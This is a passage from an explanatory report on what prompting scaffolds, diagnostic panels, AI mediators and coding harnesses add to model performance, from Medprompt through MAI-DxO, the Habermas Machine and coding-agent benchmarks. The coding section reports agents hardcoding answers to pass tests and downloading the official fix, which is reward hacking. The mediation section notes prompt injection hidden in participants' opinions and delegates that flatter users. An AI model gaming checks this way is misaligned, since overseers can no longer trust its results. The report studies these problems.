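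For each new question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program puts these five questions in the prompt as worked examples, with GPT-4's own reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time because it tends to favour certain positions. The program takes the most common answer.

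Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the score after each addition:

| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 81.7% | |
| Five random worked examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Written reasoning added | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Vote of five answers with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

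The gain from each step depends on the order in which the researchers added the steps, so it is only a rough guide to how much each step helps. Written reasoning helped most, and GPT-4 did better with its own reasoning than with reasoning written by doctors. With five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 86.9% using its own and 83.8% using what the doctors had written for Med-PaLM 2. Using twenty examples and eleven votes raised the full method's score only to 90.6%, about five more correct answers.

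Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine medical benchmarks until the method was finished. The average score was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not tailored the method to the questions they could see. Medprompt also contains nothing specific to medicine. It improved GPT-4's score on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy by 7.3 points on average, about as much as on the medical benchmarks.

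The result shows that a hospital or a rival company could beat a specialised medical model with a general one, some practice questions and five model calls per question, compared with as many as 44 for Med-PaLM 2. It does not show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general, because the two systems used different base models.

### The reasoning model that did without it

OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4 did only when prompted. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, November 2024) reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. The paper lists this as a result without worked examples, but the score matches the one in Microsoft's post for a vote of fifteen runs. A single run with a minimal prompt scored 94.9%, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt.

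Medprompt's lead on this exam therefore lasted about ten months, from November 2023 to September 2024. It would probably have lasted longer without the change in training. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from August 2024, scored 84.4% alone, only 2.7 points more than the version of GPT-4 that Medprompt had used nine months earlier. At that pace, unaided models would have taken about another year and a half to reach 90.2%. The lead was shorter on some other tests. On Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, GPT-4o alone matched GPT-4 with Medprompt at 92.7%.

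Some of Medprompt's steps made o1-preview's results worse. On MedQA, giving the model five random examples lowered its score by 1.4 points, and choosing examples similar to the question lowered it by 2.2. OpenAI advises against prompting the model to reason step by step, since it already does so. Voting still helped, but less than before, adding 0.7 points with five runs and 1.1 with fifteen. The gain may be smaller partly because some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, which may leave a model that scores 95% little room to improve.

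This is an early example of absorption, in which developers train a model to use a technique that engineers first built into the systems around models. The technique absorbed here was written reasoning, the most valuable step in the ablation.

The new model was also cheaper to run than the system it overtook. The costs per question below are the approximate totals the researchers reported, at October 2024 prices, divided by the 1,273 questions.

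| System | MedQA score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 88% | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | 4 cents |
| o1-preview, one run | 95% | 8 cents |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt (the 2023 system) | 90% | 16 cents |
| o1-preview, vote of five | 96% | 39 cents |

Medprompt was still useful to people on a tight budget who moved it to a newer model. With GPT-4o, it beat the original system at a quarter of the price and cost about half as much as one run of o1-preview, but it was no longer the most accurate option available.

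### A panel of doctors played by one model

Exam questions supply all the relevant facts, but a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests these decisions with 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

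A second model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, this model generates a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. These results could also give hints, since the case file includes the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 replies found eight that were potentially problematic and none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model grades the final diagnosis. Test costs come from a US health system's price list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

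Microsoft's system for this task is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. A single model plays five roles:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- **Dr. Stewardship** proposes cheaper tests and objects to expensive ones that would reveal little.
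- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates and then agrees on the next action. In the budgeted version, it also receives the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them. The ensemble version runs several panels separately, and another panel chooses the final diagnosis.

These are the main results with o3, the model that Bridgewater also used in its forecaster:

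| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The standard panel, which had no budget, diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases correctly than o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensemble's gain was significant, but it came from running several panels as well as from the panel design. The savings are much clearer. With a budget, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone and spent 69% less on tests. The model calls cost only about 15 cents a case.

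In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for a total of $795.

The version without a budget cost $2,339 more per case and was right only 2.0 percentage points more often, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on about six cases.

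Nori and colleagues found that the orchestrator improved accuracy more for weaker models. The average gain across the models they tested was 11 points, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models. The researchers suggest that the panel gives weaker models a method that stronger ones mostly have already, which fits what happened to Medprompt.

Two gaps in the study make it hard to know what produced the savings. All the versions of MAI-DxO use the same panel, so comparing them doesn't show which roles matter, and the evidence that Dr. Challenger helps comes from cases that the researchers read by hand. The second gap is that when o3 was tested without the orchestrator, its prompt told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention cost. Some of the 69% saving might therefore come from telling the model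 that cost matters, which could be done with one sentence in the prompt and without an orchestrator.

### The comparison with physicians

The 2025 paper also tested 21 physicians from the US and UK, who were right 19.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,963. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) emphasised that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate. This comparison was unfair to the physicians in several ways.

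The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks, colleagues and imaging resources are central to modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. King and Nori acknowledged that the physicians lacked these aids but said the restriction allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The researchers also imposed it because the cases are online and physicians could have found the answers by searching.

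All 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer cases like these to specialists. They were asked to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the main AI scores cover all 304. This difference probably did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the newer cases. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores either.

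A later version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, partly addresses the objection. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that MAI-DxO was about 83% accurate, compared with about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up, a gap of about 47 points. If the physicians in the two versions were otherwise similar, access to references raised their accuracy by about 16 points. This is strong evidence that the system is better than a generalist working alone on this kind of case, but it provides little evidence about how the system compares with a hospital team that includes specialists.

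The cases are also a poor sample of ordinary medicine. They include no healthy patients, only people whose diseases were interesting enough to publish. A system that always suspects something rare will do well on such cases, but might frighten and overtest people with a cold. The 2025 study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would make this mistake. The *Science* paper added emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

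### Tests on patients

Both case sets were simulations, and neither shows whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at a US medical centre in which real patients will use MAI-DxO directly. Until such a study has results, the evidence for MAI-DxO is limited to test scores and estimated costs.

Results for other medical AI tools suggest that high scores may not carry over to practice. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. A meta-analysis covered in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy only slightly. A doctor may ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, and testing the AI system alone does not detect either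 problem. Clinicians' input can also make a model's advice better or worse, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. That study tested models on 61 case records from the same journal, alone and after adding either expert or deliberately misleading input from a clinician.

More realistic tests of AI systems alone have produced better results. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients from real records. Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The team called for trials that follow patients forward in time to test whether better diagnoses lead to better care.

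### What newer models still need

The most useful comparison would run a 2026 model with and without the orchestrator on the same 304 cases. Outsiders could not easily run such a comparison in 2025 because Microsoft had not made the benchmark public. Other tests from 2026 show mixed results for models working alone.

On one simpler task, models no longer seem to need much help. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) tested commercial models that chose each next step directly, without an elaborate planning system. They averaged 95.2% to 96.6% accuracy. But the cases took at most three steps, so these scores cannot be compared with those on Microsoft's much harder set.

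In *VeriDx* (2026), the leading models did well when they had all the clinical information at the start, but substantially worse when it arrived in stages. They often listed too many possible diseases and failed to narrow the list as evidence came in. Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger are meant to address these problems. The reports on the *Science* paper include an example with GPT-5. A patient had been falling and bruising for months, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. On its own, GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disease and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy. This shows that a newer model can still benefit from the panel, but the researchers chose the example, so it can't show how often the panel helps.

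Models also still tend to order a lot of tests. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) found that the most accurate models were among those that requested more examinations. Some of those requests were probably worthwhile, since the leading models' diagnoses improved as evidence came in. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. In Microsoft's 2025 study, diagnosis by o3 alone had cost 2.6 times as much as diagnosis by the physicians.

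Cost savings have survived changes of model better than accuracy gains have. Medprompt's accuracy advantage disappeared within a year, and the standard MAI-DxO panel added little accuracy to o3 that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, similarly attributes most of the newer version's performance to the underlying models. MAI-DxO's savings, however, carried over from GPT-4.1, on which Microsoft mainly developed it, to the stronger o3.

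One likely reason is that developers train models to get the right answer, while how much to spend on tests depends on the patient, the hospital and whoever is paying. Even a more capable model has to be given that budget. But it may not need five simulated doctors to stay within it, and running a current model with a one-sentence spending limit would be an easy way to test this.

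## AI mediation and negotiation support

A mediator's proposal works only if the people in the dispute accept it. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator designed to predict what they will accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how they developed it and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The Habermas Machine contains two models that the researchers trained for the task, whereas Bridgewater's forecaster and Microsoft's diagnostic panel ran on general-purpose models, so it is useful for testing how far a scaffold can go without special training.

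### How the Habermas Machine works

Each group has about five members, who never talk to each other. They receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. A language model uses the opinions to draft 16 statements meant to express the group's common ground. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by several of the same researchers, calls this a "simulated election".

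The system repeats the process to produce several winning statements, which the members rank themselves. They then write critiques of the top-ranked statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and holds new simulated elections, and the members vote again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each draft a score r for each person, and the predicted chance that the person prefers draft A to draft B is

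1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer a compromise and two prefer a blunter statement. If the model drafts the compromise in three slightly different wordings, the three members may each favour a different one, and the blunt statement would then win a simple count of first choices with two votes. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts in pairs. Every wording of the compromise beats the blunt statement by three to two, so one of them wins. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory.

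### Results with British participants

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to write the group's statements. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with professionals.

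The AI statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. But participants still agreed more strongly with the AI statements after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

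Critiques from group members improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favour a statement they have worked on, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques, and groups ranked those lower.

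The discussions also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority turns a 3–2 split into 4–1 and raises the gap from 20 points to 60, so an average rise of 8 points equals one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement did not change in a control experiment where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

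This effect may not depend on AI. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that a good shared statement helps a group converge whether a person or an AI writes it. The system's clearer advantage is speed, as it wrote statements in seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

A mediator that aims for wide approval might ignore minorities. To test for this, the researchers compared each statement's position with those of the opinions it was based on. In divided groups, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Even so, the majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority side grew in only 20% to 26%.

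In a final test, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Some evidence suggested that their opinions shifted in the same direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may end up with a popular statement that repeats them.

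### Which parts needed training

The drafting model and the reward model are both fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The training data came from 2,473 participants who discussed 1,630 questions. The rest of the system is scaffolding, including the code that samples 16 drafts, counts the predicted votes and passes the critiques back to the model.

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, ablations showed that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The election combines scaffolding with a trained model, since ordinary code applies the voting rule to votes from the reward model.

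Tessler and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla model with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was larger and newer. They found evidence that the fine-tuned model did better, though the main paper gives no figures. The follow-up essay describes this as a comparison of reward models and attributes the result to fine-tuning on human preferences. If so, fine-tuning helped a small model predict people's rankings better than a large 2024 model could, but the comparison doesn't show whether groups would prefer the full system's statements to one that Gemini wrote from a single prompt.

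### Rebuilds with ordinary models

Models have improved a great deal since Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the special training may matter less now. The most detailed comparison is in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, and can propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The site's own agents run on Gemini 3 Flash without special training.

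The researchers compared ten methods of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two language models judged whether each statement represented a user better than one written from a single basic prompt. They also rated how specific its plan was, from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the methods.

| Design | Wins against the basic prompt (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Specificity (GPT / Claude) |
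|---|---|---|
| One basic prompt | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One prompt that asks for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with a different voting rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model drafts 15 statements and the agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

The last design is closest to the Habermas Machine, and it did worse than one basic prompt. One reason may be that the agents had no training in predicting what real people would prefer. Another may be that the prompt asked for drafts that took distinct policy directions, which would make broad agreement harder. Changing the voting rule made little difference.

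These results are weak evidence about human groups. They cover only ten deliberations, the users themselves did not rate the statements, and the judges' scores differed sharply for the prompt that asked for specifics. Low and colleagues conclude that this prompt produces statements that agents don't recognise as their own, but only the GPT judge's scores support that.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, rebuilt the Habermas Machine's method of selection on small off-the-shelf models. Giving it more drafts to choose from brought no clear gain. They then tried building the statement a word or part of a word at a time. A model that has read participant i's opinion gives a probability πᵢ to each possible next piece of text, and the search looks for the statement X with the highest value of

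minimum over participants i of Σ log πᵢ(next piece | text so far)

The sum measures how likely participant i's model is to write the statement, so the search favours the least satisfied participant. The search did better for that participant than the rebuilt Habermas Machine, but only on automated measures. A participant might not endorse a statement that their model is likely to write.

Another comparison suggests that a cheap model can match the Habermas Machine on at least one measure. In a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) counted how often group statements were out of line with the majority's position. The figure was 56% for both the Habermas Machine and GPT-4.1 Nano, and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. A high figure isn't necessarily a fault, because a careful compromise may also count as out of line.

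Without special training, a current model can probably write good drafts, but there is some reason to doubt that it predicts votes well. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The experiment simulated discussions, not rankings, but a mediator with the same bias would predict agreement where there is none.

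Small groups can avoid the problem by ranking the drafts themselves. Sixteen drafts of 126 words each would come to about 2,000 words per round, but four would be easy to read. Predicted votes matter more for large groups or for people with little time. Tessler and colleagues have published their training data, so other developers could also fine-tune a newer model on it.

### Does agreement mean that the process worked?

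Several critics question whether approval is the right target. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts that people preferred the AI statements but calls the result "underdetermined". Participants may have thought through each other's reasons, or the system may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The control experiment shows that reading other opinions was not enough to make participants converge, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

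*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection from Volpe, who argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not want the search for consensus to structure a discussion. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

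MINT's *Letter in Science* (2025) describes a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants trust the mediator because it seems objective, without understanding the choices behind its training and voting rule. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the statements, so this trust could have affected their ratings. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

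### From discussion to negotiation

Tessler and colleagues tested the system only on members of the public discussing policy, though they suggest contracts, conflict resolution and diplomacy as possible uses. Diplomats have instructions from a government, secrets to protect and reasons to bluff, so success with volunteers who had little to lose is limited evidence that the method would help at a peace conference.

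Tests with ordinary models have also focused on discussion. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Mistral Large 2 and AI21's Jamba as facilitators of discussions in Greek. Habermolt gives each person an AI delegate, which a negotiation system would also need, but the evidence about it comes from its own developers. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, and only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions had ever revised one. Some users may have been satisfied, but others probably never checked what their agents had written.

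Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes a design for automated negotiation. Each side explains its wishes to its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can receive confidential information from both. The delegates return with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs. The design is meant for developers and comes with no test results. Forethought suggests starting with decisions such as the temperature of an office.

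Better models can't fully solve the problem of private information. Suppose a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay $70. The seller may tell the mediator $60 and the buyer $50, each hoping for a better price, and no deal will appear possible. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, under standard assumptions, no voluntary system can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In the textbook case, each side's true value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible system makes a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and it loses about 16% of the possible gains.

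Forethought hopes to find designs in which lying rarely benefits the liar, or in which people can't easily work out when it does. The second approach may become less reliable as delegates improve, because a capable delegate could calculate the best lie for its user.

### What better engineering can't supply

Forethought puts facilitation and negotiation in one group of tools, and arbitration and confidential verification in another, called "assurance and privacy". The obstacles differ too:

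| Tool | What current models can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Interview people privately, map disagreements and draft proposals | Protection against manipulation, and a process people prefer to an ordinary meeting |
| Negotiation | Help in low-stakes trials | Security for high stakes, and delegates that serve a user's real interests instead of flattering them |
| Arbitration | Read contracts, gather documents and explain a basic ruling | Good judgement on conflicting evidence, proof of neutrality and legal recognition |
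| Confidential verification | Support early prototypes | Very high reliability, and proof that the system can't leak data |

Facilitation is the closest to practical use. In Forethought's design, the system would interview 3 to 300 people, present a summary, and revise its proposals until the group could accept one. The Habermas Machine already does part of this, and newer models can process far more text. Manipulation remains a risk, since a participant could hide instructions to the model in a written opinion. Gudiño-Rosero found that the success of such attacks varied with the balance of opinions and the style of argument, and tested defences, including a detector for suspicious input.

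However good the model is, companies won't accept an AI ruling on a large contract unless they trust the system to be neutral and expect courts to enforce the result. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision binding. This could build a record that helps later systems win trust, even after a new model replaces the first.

Confidential verification is harder. Suppose one laboratory wants to prove to another that it has kept an agreement, without revealing its research. Both would agree on questions for an AI auditor, which would read the first laboratory's records, report its conclusions and delete the data. The second laboratory would need assurance that the records are complete and genuine, and the first that the auditor won't leak them. Search, repeated model calls and voting can't provide either assurance. The laboratories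 might need hardware that proves which program is running, and perhaps physical inspections.

### Price-fixing, crime and coups

Forethought warns that people can use the same tools to coordinate for harmful purposes. Companies could fix prices, criminals could organise, and a small group could plan a coup. AI companies could collude against everyone else. Confidential tools carry the greatest risk, because outsiders can't see what the users are agreeing to.

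Verification could be especially useful to a price-fixing cartel. Cartels are unstable because each member is tempted to profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price. An auditor that checked every member's sales without revealing customer lists would help remove that temptation. Checking compliance with a treaty is much the same job, so a developer could not easily build a tool that worked only for treaties. Similarly, someone could use the selection step in the Habermas Machine to pick the draft most likely to change people's minds.

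Forethought still favours building some versions. Without better coordination, competition may push AI developers to move faster than any of them thinks is safe. The tools could also help the public organise against cartels and coups. Forethought expects someone to build them anyway, perhaps with less care, and argues that those who start early can influence the design and widen access. It considers some tools, such as open facilitation, unlikely to do much harm, but regards the overall balance of benefits and harms as an open question.

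If someone will build these tools anyway, that is a better reason to design them safely than to build them quickly. An early push may bring them only a few months sooner, and criminals would get them sooner too. The case for speed is stronger for open facilitation, where secrecy is not part of the product and the technology already works reasonably well.

### Mediators with the same blind spots

Many AI mediation services would probably run on a few commercial models. If Claude handles a certain kind of conflict badly, or favours certain positions, every mediator built on it will tend to do the same. A flaw in a popular model could therefore affect thousands of disputes, far more than one human mediator's mistake would. The flaw would also be hard to notice, because a second opinion from another service might come from the same model.

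Habermolt shows how a model's habits can hide differences between people. In one deliberation on the site, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. The two groups of users may have differed, and the second group had only 33 opinions, but the gap suggests that asking people directly preserves more of their disagreement.

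Using several models may not help much. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to each other, at 0.747. Kohli also found that nine models were worth only about two independent votes. Before relying on an AI mediator, the parties could give it past disputes with the names of the two sides swapped and see whether its proposals change. That would reveal a bias toward one party, but not a bias toward a type of solution. Human mediators from each side would be more likely to catch the second kind of bias.

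## Coding and puzzle-solving agents: one model in different harnesses

Coding is a good place to measure what a harness adds because software can test a program within minutes, while people may need months to find out whether a negotiated compromise works. Researchers have run many coding experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the harness.

A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. The model reads the relevant files and sends the harness a command, such as to change a line or run the program's tests. The harness carries out the command and returns the result. If a test still fails, the model can use the error message to help work out what to fix, then try again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or text.

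METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several versions of this loop. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is very simple and has only the steps above. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate them, with only the highest-rated action going ahead. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both commercial harnesses, are mostly simple loops with much longer instructions, though Claude Code can also start extra agents to search files or plan.

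### Why automatic checks matter

An automatic check helps an agent correct its work during an attempt and can also pick out a working answer from several. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that agents that checked their own answers, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which uses real software projects, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. Some of this difference may arise because agents are more likely to reach testing on easy tasks.

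Extra attempts don't help on tasks that an agent fails every time. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), an agent tried each benchmark task four times and succeeded on 64% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 73% of tasks, far below the 98% expected if every task were equally hard. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would therefore have raised the success rate by nine points.

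A fallible check is much less useful. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its tries, and the check passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is correct is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)

or about 17%. More tries make it more likely that something will pass, but they don't make that answer any more likely to be correct.

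Agents also find ways around checks. Kapoor and colleagues saw some of them write plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's official fix in 71% of early trials with web access. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

### Changing the harness and changing the model

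Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, they also compared a general-purpose harness they had built with specialised ones, using the same models. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, the specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of real software bugs, it did better in 11 of 12. The general-purpose harness usually cost less.

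A specialised harness can go out of date, however. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, compared their CORE-Agent harness with Claude Code on four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

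After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95%. The team suggested two explanations for the jump from 42% to 78%. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

METR's results make the second explanation more plausible. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the very simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. If Opus 4.5 depended heavily on Claude Code, it should have done worse with ReAct. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples. But METR's tasks are different, and its agents worked without the human user that the commercial harnesses were designed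 for.

A difference between two harnesses could also be due to chance, since the same agent often gets different results when it runs twice. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning agents with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On 45 hard software bugs, rerunning an agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and switching the harness also changed 13%. Switching the model changed 26%.

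On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. With one Qwen model, however, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others, probably in part because it did not let the model continue when an answer was cut off at the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard bugs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Costs varied more than success rates. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success.

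Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the two effects from public leaderboards, using the equation

log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − task difficulty

The pairing term accounts for the possibility that a harness suits one model better than another. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, models accounted for 88% of the variance in agents' ability, harnesses for 8% and pairings for 4%. On a task with a 50% chance of success, a harness one standard deviation above average would raise the chance to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation above average would raise it to about 82%.

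On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, models accounted for 81% of the variation in scores and harnesses for 14%, among entries where the same models and harnesses appeared in enough combinations to separate their effects. The interval for harnesses was wide, from 2% to 39%. Both leaderboards include weak models as well as strong ones, which makes the model effect look large. An engineer who already uses the best model cannot gain much by switching models, so the harness may be the main thing left to improve.

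By contrast, *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, found that changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the model. Moving a model called HY4 to another harness raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model made a difference of 5.1 to 6.0 points. These comparisons involved only three models, two of them versions of HY4.

| Study | Changing the harness | Changing the model |
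|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hard bugs | 13% of outcomes change, the same as in a rerun | 26% of outcomes change |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8% of variance in ability | 88% of variance in ability |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 0.3% of variance in outcomes | 2.7% of variance in outcomes |
| *DeltaScience* | 11.0 points | 5.1 to 6.0 points |

### When a harness holds the model back

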